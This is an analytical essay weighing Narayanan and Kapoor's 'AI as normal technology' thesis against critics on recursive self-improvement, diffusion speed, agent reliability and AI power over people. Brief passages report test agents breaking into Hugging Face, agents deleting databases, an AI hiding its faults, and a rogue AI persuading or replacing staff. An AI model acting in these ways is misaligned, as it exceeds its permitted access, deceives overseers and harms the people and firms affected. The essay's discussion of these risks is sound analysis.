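Narayanan's most recent account of what is missing, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, is more specific. He agreed that capability had risen sharply over about two years, but said that reliability, which his team measures separately, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He argued that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that creativity is the clearest example of a task whose results are not. He said that people improve how they think about a problem while they work on it, sometimes by sleeping on it,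 and that today's systems cannot. He called these ideas hypotheses and said that humanlike AI was still a very long way off.

In the same talk, he split the idea of AGI into four: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He said that none of them implies any of the others, and compared using one word for all four to having one name for the islands of Hawaii as your ship gets close to them. He then agreed with people who say that AGI is already here, in the sense that existing models have the potential to transform the economy once people have dealt with the obstacles to using them. In the book he co-wrote two years earlier, AGI was a "serious long-term possibility". He can now say that a version of it has arrived without contradicting himself, because he never thought its arrival would immediately change much.

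Neither the keynote nor the May 2025 essay adds a rung to the ladder, though there is a case for one under the authors' own definition. The shop can now ask an AI agent to deal with its customer emails, and the agent can sort them, look up the orders and draft the replies. The shop gets several tasks done for the effort of one, which is a step up on the second measure. The first measure hardly changes, because a one-sentence request cannot get much shorter, so it will be a poor gauge of progress from here on.

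The claim that AI is "not very high up" the ladder is now hard to defend for software and mathematics, at least where a computer can check the answer. It remains plausible for work that nobody knows how to test. This division is less reassuring about existential risk than about jobs, because some of the most dangerous tasks are easy to verify. For example, an attacker who tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether it worked.

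## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Premise 2 is that AI will rapidly improve itself. In the argument, a company has an AI that can do some of the research that produced it. The company runs thousands of copies, which find better ways to train models. Each new model is better at research than the last, so it finds the next improvement sooner.

Suppose the first turn takes 12 months and each later turn takes half as long as the last. The turns take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, so any number of them fits within two years. But if improvements get harder to find at the same rate as AI gets better at finding them, every turn takes 12 months. If the difficulty grows faster than that, each turn takes longer than the last and progress slows, even with AI doing all the work.

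The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even full automation of research may not lead to one if ideas become harder to find, or if something else that research needs, such as computing power, runs short.

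### Decades of automation

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software has long helped to build better software. Early programmers wrote in binary code, which was slow and error-prone. Compilers then let them write in languages like Fortran and COBOL, which the compilers translated into machine code. Cloud platforms later reduced setting up a server from hours of work to a few clicks, and language models now turn English into code, "albeit imperfectly". In a passage Lee quotes in his Understanding AI review, they argue that AI could never have reached its present stage without heavily automated development. Lee adds that Meta used older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1.

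Based on this history, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the share of automated work to keep rising, with no single moment of takeoff. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that automated research might bring "unbounded speedups" in AI methods, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely.

The history shows that people can automate a lot of AI development without setting off an intelligence explosion, but it is a poor guide to what happens when little human work remains. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, and AI does its part a hundred times faster than they do. If AI can do half of the work, the project takes 50.5 days, about half as long. If AI can do 90 days' worth, the project takes about 11 days, and if it can do 99 days' worth, about two. Automating the last few days of work therefore speeds up the project more than automating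 the first 50.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it to make the opposite point. In August 2026, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that if stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of everything else would make little difference overall. That is true when the bottlenecks make up much of the work. Lee's suggestion that AI development may be so automated by the time AGI arrives that AGI has little left to accelerate fits the law less well, because whatever work people still do at that point will determine how fast development goes.

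Continuity alone does not settle how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project, whose model predicts steep progress without jumps, compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski down. The group also notes that the delays Narayanan and Kapoor expect between inventing a technology and using it are shortest inside AI companies, which face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use their latest models for their own work.

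### Chess in hours, driving in decades

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that new abilities need data from the world. Their main example compares AlphaZero, the chess program, with self-driving cars. Both improve through a feedback loop. Better driving software can handle more realistic conditions, the cars then collect better data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. AlphaZero went through its loop in a few hours, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades.

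A computer can simulate chess perfectly, and losing a game does no harm, so AlphaZero could play as many games as its hardware allowed. Developers of self-driving cars cannot put a million unproven vehicles on the road to learn from their mistakes. Safety limits how much they can scale up from one round of learning to the next. In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts underestimated how hard it would be to collect this kind of data and learn from it. Waymo worked for more than a decade before it could launch a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, and in 2024 its cars still needed occasional help from remote operators.

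Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty in many other fields because "most human knowledge is tacit and cannot be codified". An experienced claims handler, for example, knows which documents look wrong and which colleague to ask, but nobody has written this down. AI systems might have to learn such things separately in each industry, or even each company, and companies may refuse to share their data. Other knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

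The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. Any limit the real world places on how fast driving can be learned must therefore be loose. The group thinks AI takes longer because of poor data efficiency, meaning it learns less from the same amount of experience. It expects data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills, and sees no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level. By the same reasoning, a system that learned efficiently enough might learn a great deal about society from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT already has each day.

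In the comments, a reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected to the teenager example. To turn right, a rider has to point the handlebars slightly left, which few riders realize they are doing. Instructors don't teach this; they tell learners to look where they want to go, and the body does almost everything else. The reader suggested that evolution had already built the necessary circuits for other purposes, such as balancing on two feet, and that learners only connect them to new controls. If so, people's advantage over AI at driving is partly inherited, and better data efficiency alone would not close the gap. Another commenter replied that learners may instead be drawing on the many tasks they have already mastered, and that an AI with similar experience could do the same.

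The objection weakens the example, since 10 hours at the wheel is only the last part of a teenager's preparation, but it does not show that machines must always learn slowly. A developer who gives one system the equivalent preparation can copy it into every later system, whereas each teenager has to start afresh. The comparison is also unfair because people tolerate teenagers who drive passably and have a lot of accidents, but expect a driverless taxi to handle rare events from the start. Developers spent some of those two decades proving that the cars were safe, and they would have to do the same for a system that learned faster.

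Whether AI research resembles chess or driving matters more for premise 2. Much of it takes place on computers, where failed experiments can do little harm and a score shows whether a change worked. Tacit knowledge in hospitals and slow drug trials limit what AI can learn about the rest of the world, but they do not obstruct this work. An AI could therefore become extraordinary at training models and still know little about running a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument against AI quickly becoming superhuman at everything, but a weaker one against a self-improvement loop inside AI companies.

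### Whether more papers mean more ideas

The essay also gives reasons to think AI research could slow down. The number of papers on AI has been doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the field is producing new central ideas nearly that fast. They say AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular approaches and for decades neglected neural networks, which now dominate the field. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has been dominant for most of the past decade even though its limitations are well known.

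Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If that is true of AI research, a company that uses thousands of agents to write papers could make the problem worse.

The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity might one day hold AI research back, but says that by every measure the research is currently moving very fast. Results are better evidence of progress than paper counts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Researchers achieved this largely without replacing the transformer, so a field can improve quickly while keeping its central idea. The remaining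 doubt is whether the present approach can ever provide certain abilities, such as lasting learning from experience.

### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish results on how well their models do AI research, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Cunningham and colleagues call the results mixed. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems. The test problems also differ from those researchers face when training real models.

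In July 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this contribution. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of steadily growing automation as well as their critics' forecast.

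Cunningham and colleagues cite *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic give two figures. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more research. When deciding what to do next in an AI project, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The second figure matters more, because choosing what to try is the part of research that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to remain difficult for AI.

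### How strong the loop is

These figures don't measure whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues, most of them economists, tried to estimate when AI progress would speed up even if a company added no more staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model links three quantities in a circle. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

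(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because each round of improvement then causes a smaller one.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. To break even, each extra point must then make AI research about 15% more productive, and there is almost no direct evidence of how much it does. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

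To see whether AI has come close to this, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

At 9% per point, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 5.5%, then 3%. The improvements keep shrinking and compound to about 24% in total. At 20% per point, a 10% improvement would lead to one of 12%, then 14%, and the improvements would keep growing.

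Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

But the margin depends on a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, the break-even value would fall to about 7%, and the loop, at 9%, would already exceed it. The 9% is also an average over all 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the earliest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation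 is therefore moderate evidence that no runaway loop had begun, but weak evidence about the next few years.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold using a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The transition need not happen at any particular level of capability, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI does not mark a threshold. But it can also happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, so a government that waits for visible acceleration could be warned late. Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification, so a run of impressive new models is ambiguous evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

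Even a self-sustaining loop might run out of gains. Suppose a training run spends half of its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process came to need no computing power at all, the run would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think an acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, like software and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, with one reservation. An AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns efficiently from little experience, which would remove the limit that the self-driving comparison depends on.

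### Two attempts at open-ended research

In most tests of AI research, a system tries to improve a score. Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested an AI agent on research that has no score to improve. They gave it the main research question, without the answer, from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent had to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors graded it as they would a conference submission.

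One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

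Both papers failed, with the personality paper scoring 2 and the detector paper scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with ideas that the original authors found reasonable, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small and poorly designed tests. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could work. Software reviewers repeatedly identified serious problems with the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents left more than half of the model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

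However, the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken computing environments and reported negative results honestly. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software setup and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

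Trehan and Chopra (2026) had similar trouble in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Three of their four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth attempt produced a paper that was accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

Kirgis and colleagues provide the best direct support for Narayanan and Kapoor in this dispute, but their sample of two questions is very small. The graders, who were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. The study did not compare the agents with people given six days to answer the same questions, and NeurIPS also rejects many papers by human researchers. The researchers disclose that members of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future,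 and they recruited collaborators with other views. The study is fairly strong evidence that these agents could not replace a good researcher in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about how long that will last.

It also leaves open whether the loop needs this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open questions and how much comes from raising well-defined scores, which agents already do better than people on some tasks. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect work on well-defined scores to bring faster progress on narrow goals, such as making models cheaper to run, but no explosion. They add that solving one bottleneck may reveal other, unnoticed ones. This has happened before, but the prediction is hard to test because a critic cannot show that an unknown obstacle is absent.

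Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, in the original study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

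## Why the authors expect AI's effects to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects on the world will be slow even if AI learns to improve itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that their reasons apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They argue that the pace depends on how fast people turn new methods into products and reorganize their work around them. This is their answer to premise 3, that AI's effects will reach the rest of the world fast.

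### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor use four terms to describe how AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require changes to organizations, laws and social norms.

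For example, researchers invent a language model, a software company uses it to build a tool that finds unusual clauses in contracts, and one lawyer adopts the tool. Diffusion is far advanced only when law firms assume that everybody uses such tools in deciding how many junior lawyers to hire, what to charge and whom to hold responsible.

In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example, a measure of progress and some speed limits for each stage, and he splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation:

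| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Finishing the product and making it reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalized software | Economic indicators | Changing organizations, laws and norms |

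Turning an AI model into a product can take a lot of ordinary work. Social media recommendation systems rely on increasingly general machine learning models, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that the business rules, interface and other components around the model can still amount to about a million lines of code.

The stages also depend on one another, since developers need to see a product fail in real use before they can fix it. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra says this causes delays because developers have to wait for the data and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the bugs remain. Regulators slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. The American Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the norm in such areas, partly because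 their survey of about 50 predictive systems found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

### Electricity

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric dynamos were, in a phrase the authors borrow, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which electricity allowed because each machine could have its own motor and stand wherever the work needed it. Workers then had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train people differently. Each industry had to find out by experiment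 what worked.

Unlike electricity, AI doesn't need new wiring, and anyone with a phone can try a new chatbot on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a product for a long time before they change their habits to make good use of it. AI still requires companies to reorganize work, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI will face more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help them with the engineering and paperwork.

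The larger problem is that the 40 years measure how long electricity took to raise productivity across a whole economy. That is the right comparison for a forecast of economic growth, but a technology can do great harm long before then, because a criminal or an army can use it while most firms are still working out what it is good for.

### Two ways to count users

A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those gains are a quarter of the share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people get about 25% more done while using AI.

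The same study reported that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted within three years of its first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is unfair because computers were expensive while chatbots can be free, and because the figures leave out how many hours people spent using either. They say AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC on some measures.

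The AI Futures Project doubts that hours of use show how much a technology matters. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy out of a chatbot in one sitting. (Several news outlets suspected that this happened with President Trump's April 2025 tariffs, but the government denied it.) The group prefers to look at what users are willing to pay, which it says is growing at a historically fast rate.

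Spending on AI is also an imperfect measure of its effects. Factory owners bought electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, so customers could pay a lot for AI long before it made them more productive.

### Passing the bar exam

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people overestimate the speed of AI's effects partly because they read benchmark scores as forecasts. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. But the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at memorizing and applying, and it tests much less of the work lawyers do with clients and courts.

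Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks tend to leave out the tasks that matter most. It is easy to check whether a system has sorted legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. Court filings are much harder to grade, since good lawyers can disagree about strategy, but automating them would change the profession far more. Forecasts can have the same weakness. The forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its users gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor say this definition is too weak to show even whether AI will replace professional workers.

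Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show employment in radiology projected to grow for decades. He adds that nobody seems to have identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

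This is good evidence that a high score does not predict job loss. It is weaker evidence about tasks that people can hand over completely to AI, or about users who do not need a profession's approval.

### The capability-reliability gap

A system that can do the real task may still not do it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to useful AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers do not treat good average performance as proof that a system is reliable.

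The researchers split reliability into four parts. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A robust agent copes when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request. A predictable agent is less confident when it is about to fail, and a safe agent does little damage when it fails. They measured these parts with 12 metrics, then averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They left out safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

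Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two. Agent B completes each task on four attempts out of five. A company can give Agent A the eight tasks and keep the other two for its staff, but it can't predict when Agent B will fail. The researchers score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and average over the tasks. Agent A scores 1, since *p* is always 1 or 0, and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

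The team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, a customer service simulation and a set of general assistant tasks such as looking things up on the web and working with files. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Recent models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. On the assistant tasks, however, they were no better than earlier models at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

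In *New Paper*, a February 2026 summary in their newsletter, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time for unreliability to stop mattering. An agent that handles 100 requests a day makes about one mistake a day if it is right 99% of the time, one every ten days at 99.9%, and one in almost three years at 99.999%. The researchers do not think agents built on language models are on course to reach such figures.

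The authors also acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in their data continued in a straight line. They reject the straight line because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That assumption may be right, but the data cover too little of the range to test it.

The measurements are also limited to two benchmarks, a narrow sample of work, with only one software setup for each. The team dropped 24 of the 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The agents looked more predictable without those tasks, so some of their apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys. The study is decent evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but weak evidence about how long the lag will last.

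Unreliability also restrains only people who bear the consequences of an agent's failures. A bank cannot let an agent send money to the wrong customers once a day, but a fraudster whose agent fails nine times out of ten can run it again.

### A personal assistant that works

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan says in the Asterisk conversation that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because such a product would avoid the slow work of building and debugging a separate application for each task.

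M.G. Siegler of the technology blog Spyglass describes a race in which Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google were all preparing or releasing assistants. The makers of OpenClaw, an assistant that was already available, promised that its second version would fix a complicated setup process. Siegler also mentions a backlash over security and trust, and asks whether the products will "actually work this time", which suggests that no assistant had clearly passed Narayanan's test when Siegler wrote. Narayanan's deadline is somewhat arbitrary, though, and an assistant that worked in 2027 should change his view almost as much as one that met it.

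### Eight times the code

Software is the hardest case for a theory of slow diffusion, because programmers adopted AI very quickly and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor address this case in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026). They describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and being accountable for it. AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two much as they were.

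Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

The two numbers can both be true because writing code is only part of developers' work. If AI made writing code eight times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% gain in output would imply that writing code had taken up about a quarter of developers' time. That share is plausible, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which estimates ranged from 9% to 61%. With that share, even writing code instantly would raise output by only about 36%. This calculation is rough, because agents may write more lines than a job needs.

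The effects on employment have also been gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, though by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had put to use. New York State began asking companies in March 2025 whether AI was behind their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one, Nespresso, had said yes.

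Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the outer layers will resist automation however capable AI becomes. They give two kinds of reason, which are not equally strong. The first is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release important software that the team doesn't understand, but better AI could change this. The second is that people can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep humans accountable. They may not do so, and a company whose rivals have stopped checking AI's work may feel that it has to stop too.

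They answer that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases make the news because they are unusual. In the same piece, they call the lack of data on whether poorly supervised use is increasing one of the most critical gaps in what we know. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the stories are rare exceptions or early examples of a growing problem. The missing data matters more for safety than the employment figures, since engineers could keep their jobs and still stop reading the code.

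### What slow deployment would buy

If harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, slow deployment leaves time to correct early mistakes. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

Time helps only if people can survive the first failures and work out what caused them. The authors' own comparison of cars and social media shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. When a driverless car hits someone, everybody knows whose car it was. Critics have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but the research is still contested, and regulators have been slow to act despite having had years to do so. Slow diffusion would therefore give little protection against harms that are hard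 to trace, or against an AI that hid its faults until it mattered.

Harm can also come before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents still being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR confirmed the break-in in a report the following month.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project thinks that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have focused on the most careful ones. Its members wrote their reply days after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" following what they describe as an untested update. The company briefly took Grok offline, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

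They also argue that professionals no longer wait for their institutions to adopt AI. They cite the 76% of doctors who had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Scott Alexander says that he and a growing number of his fellow doctors type in a treatment plan and ask the model for red flags.

Like the 40% figure that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized, these figures count the people who use AI but don't measure how much they rely on it. The doctor in Alexander's example also checks the output and remains responsible for the patient. Rabanser and his colleagues would call this augmentation and hold it to a lower standard than an agent that acts alone. But the figures do weaken the idea that slow institutions provide a checkpoint, because a hospital that never decided to use a chatbot did not test it either.

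Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the claim about aggressive adopters by arguing that markets and regulators punish them. Waymo, which they credit with a strong safety culture, has done best among companies developing self-driving cars. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But three companies in one industry are a small sample, and in this industry failures were public and officials could revoke a licence.

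Those conditions are weakest among the adopters that the AI Futures Project cares about most. An AI company that uses its newest model for its own research doesn't have to satisfy outside customers. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025, over a year earlier than the group's scenario had predicted.

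Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, and one of their own comparisons shows how much this weakens their argument. To explain why countries need not race to deploy unsafe AI, they contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Countries that run dangerous reactors suffer most of the damage themselves, so nobody raced to build them carelessly, but nuclear weapons did set off an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States. If military AI spreads more like nuclear weapons than like electric power, there will not be decades of warning where the danger may be greatest.

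## Capability, power and people equipped with AI

However fast AI spreads, it threatens humanity's survival only if it gains power over people, as premise 4 says it will. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise because they think that people will have AI too and that an AI acting alone will be no more capable than people who use AI.

### The line from mouse to machine

People who fear superintelligence often picture intelligence as a line, with mice near one end, chimpanzees further along and humans further still. In this picture, an AI that improves itself passes us and keeps going. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a machine far more intelligent than us would decide what happens to humans.

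In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no clear definition, especially across species, and can't be measured on a single scale. Their main objection, though, is that we should be measuring power instead, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, which they think people owe mainly to their technology. In a passage of the book quoted in Lee's Understanding AI review, they write that prehistoric people were only slightly better than animals at shaping their surroundings. Human biology has changed little since then, but advances in knowledge and tools now let people alter the planet's climate. By this measure, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors.

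Lee thinks intelligence gave people power mainly by allowing them to build larger and more complex societies. A few thousand years ago, some societies grew big enough to support specialists in mining and metalworking, whose tools and weapons gave them an edge over their neighbours. Modern societies have thousands of kinds of specialist, and building an aircraft carrier takes a great many of them.

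The comparison with our ancestors shows that bigger brains can't explain why human power has grown, but it doesn't explain why humans built up technology and chimpanzees didn't. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Scharfman asks how people developed technology in the first place, if not through intelligence. Comparing two groups of humans can't answer that question, because both groups have human brains.

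Humans took many thousands of years to accumulate their technology, but an AI starts with much of what they have written down and can already use software tools. If tools and organization make a species powerful, we should ask whether AI could have them without people. At present it mostly couldn't, because power stations and chip factories need people to run them, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, and a rogue AI would have to persuade, pay or replace the staff. This dependence on people is a better reason to doubt a takeover than any argument about what intelligence is, though it will weaken as companies automate the work.

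### Whether intelligence can be ranked

The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about definitions by pointing out that size is hard to define too, yet everybody knows a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Its reply retells *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In its retelling, size isn't one-dimensional, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner. If size means weight, a hot-air balloon might have a negative size. And perhaps a person standing on top of a train is larger than either the train or the person alone.

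The group thinks intelligence works the same way. We can't say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew. Scharfman makes the same point about her readers and mice.

This is right, because if one thing exceeds another on every dimension, the weight we give to each doesn't matter. A jumbo jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger by any measure. AI isn't yet in that position. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems passed human experts on a growing set of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, but that people kept decisive advantages in areas including long-horizon reliability and genuinely novel problems. So whether AI in 2026 is more intelligent than people depends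 on which abilities we count. That may change, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to assume it won't, since they expect capabilities to keep increasing.

Another paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), argues against using humans as a reference point on the line of intelligence. People can't see their own blind spots, it argues, so they make a poor standard of generality. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the line, but it isn't reassuring, because if people are less general than they think, machines have more room to surpass them.

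The joke about size does much less damage to the rest of their position. A jumbo jet is larger than its pilot, and the pilot flies it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every ranking their critics propose and still ask who is in control. (A jet has no aims of its own, of course, which is the difference that worries their critics.)

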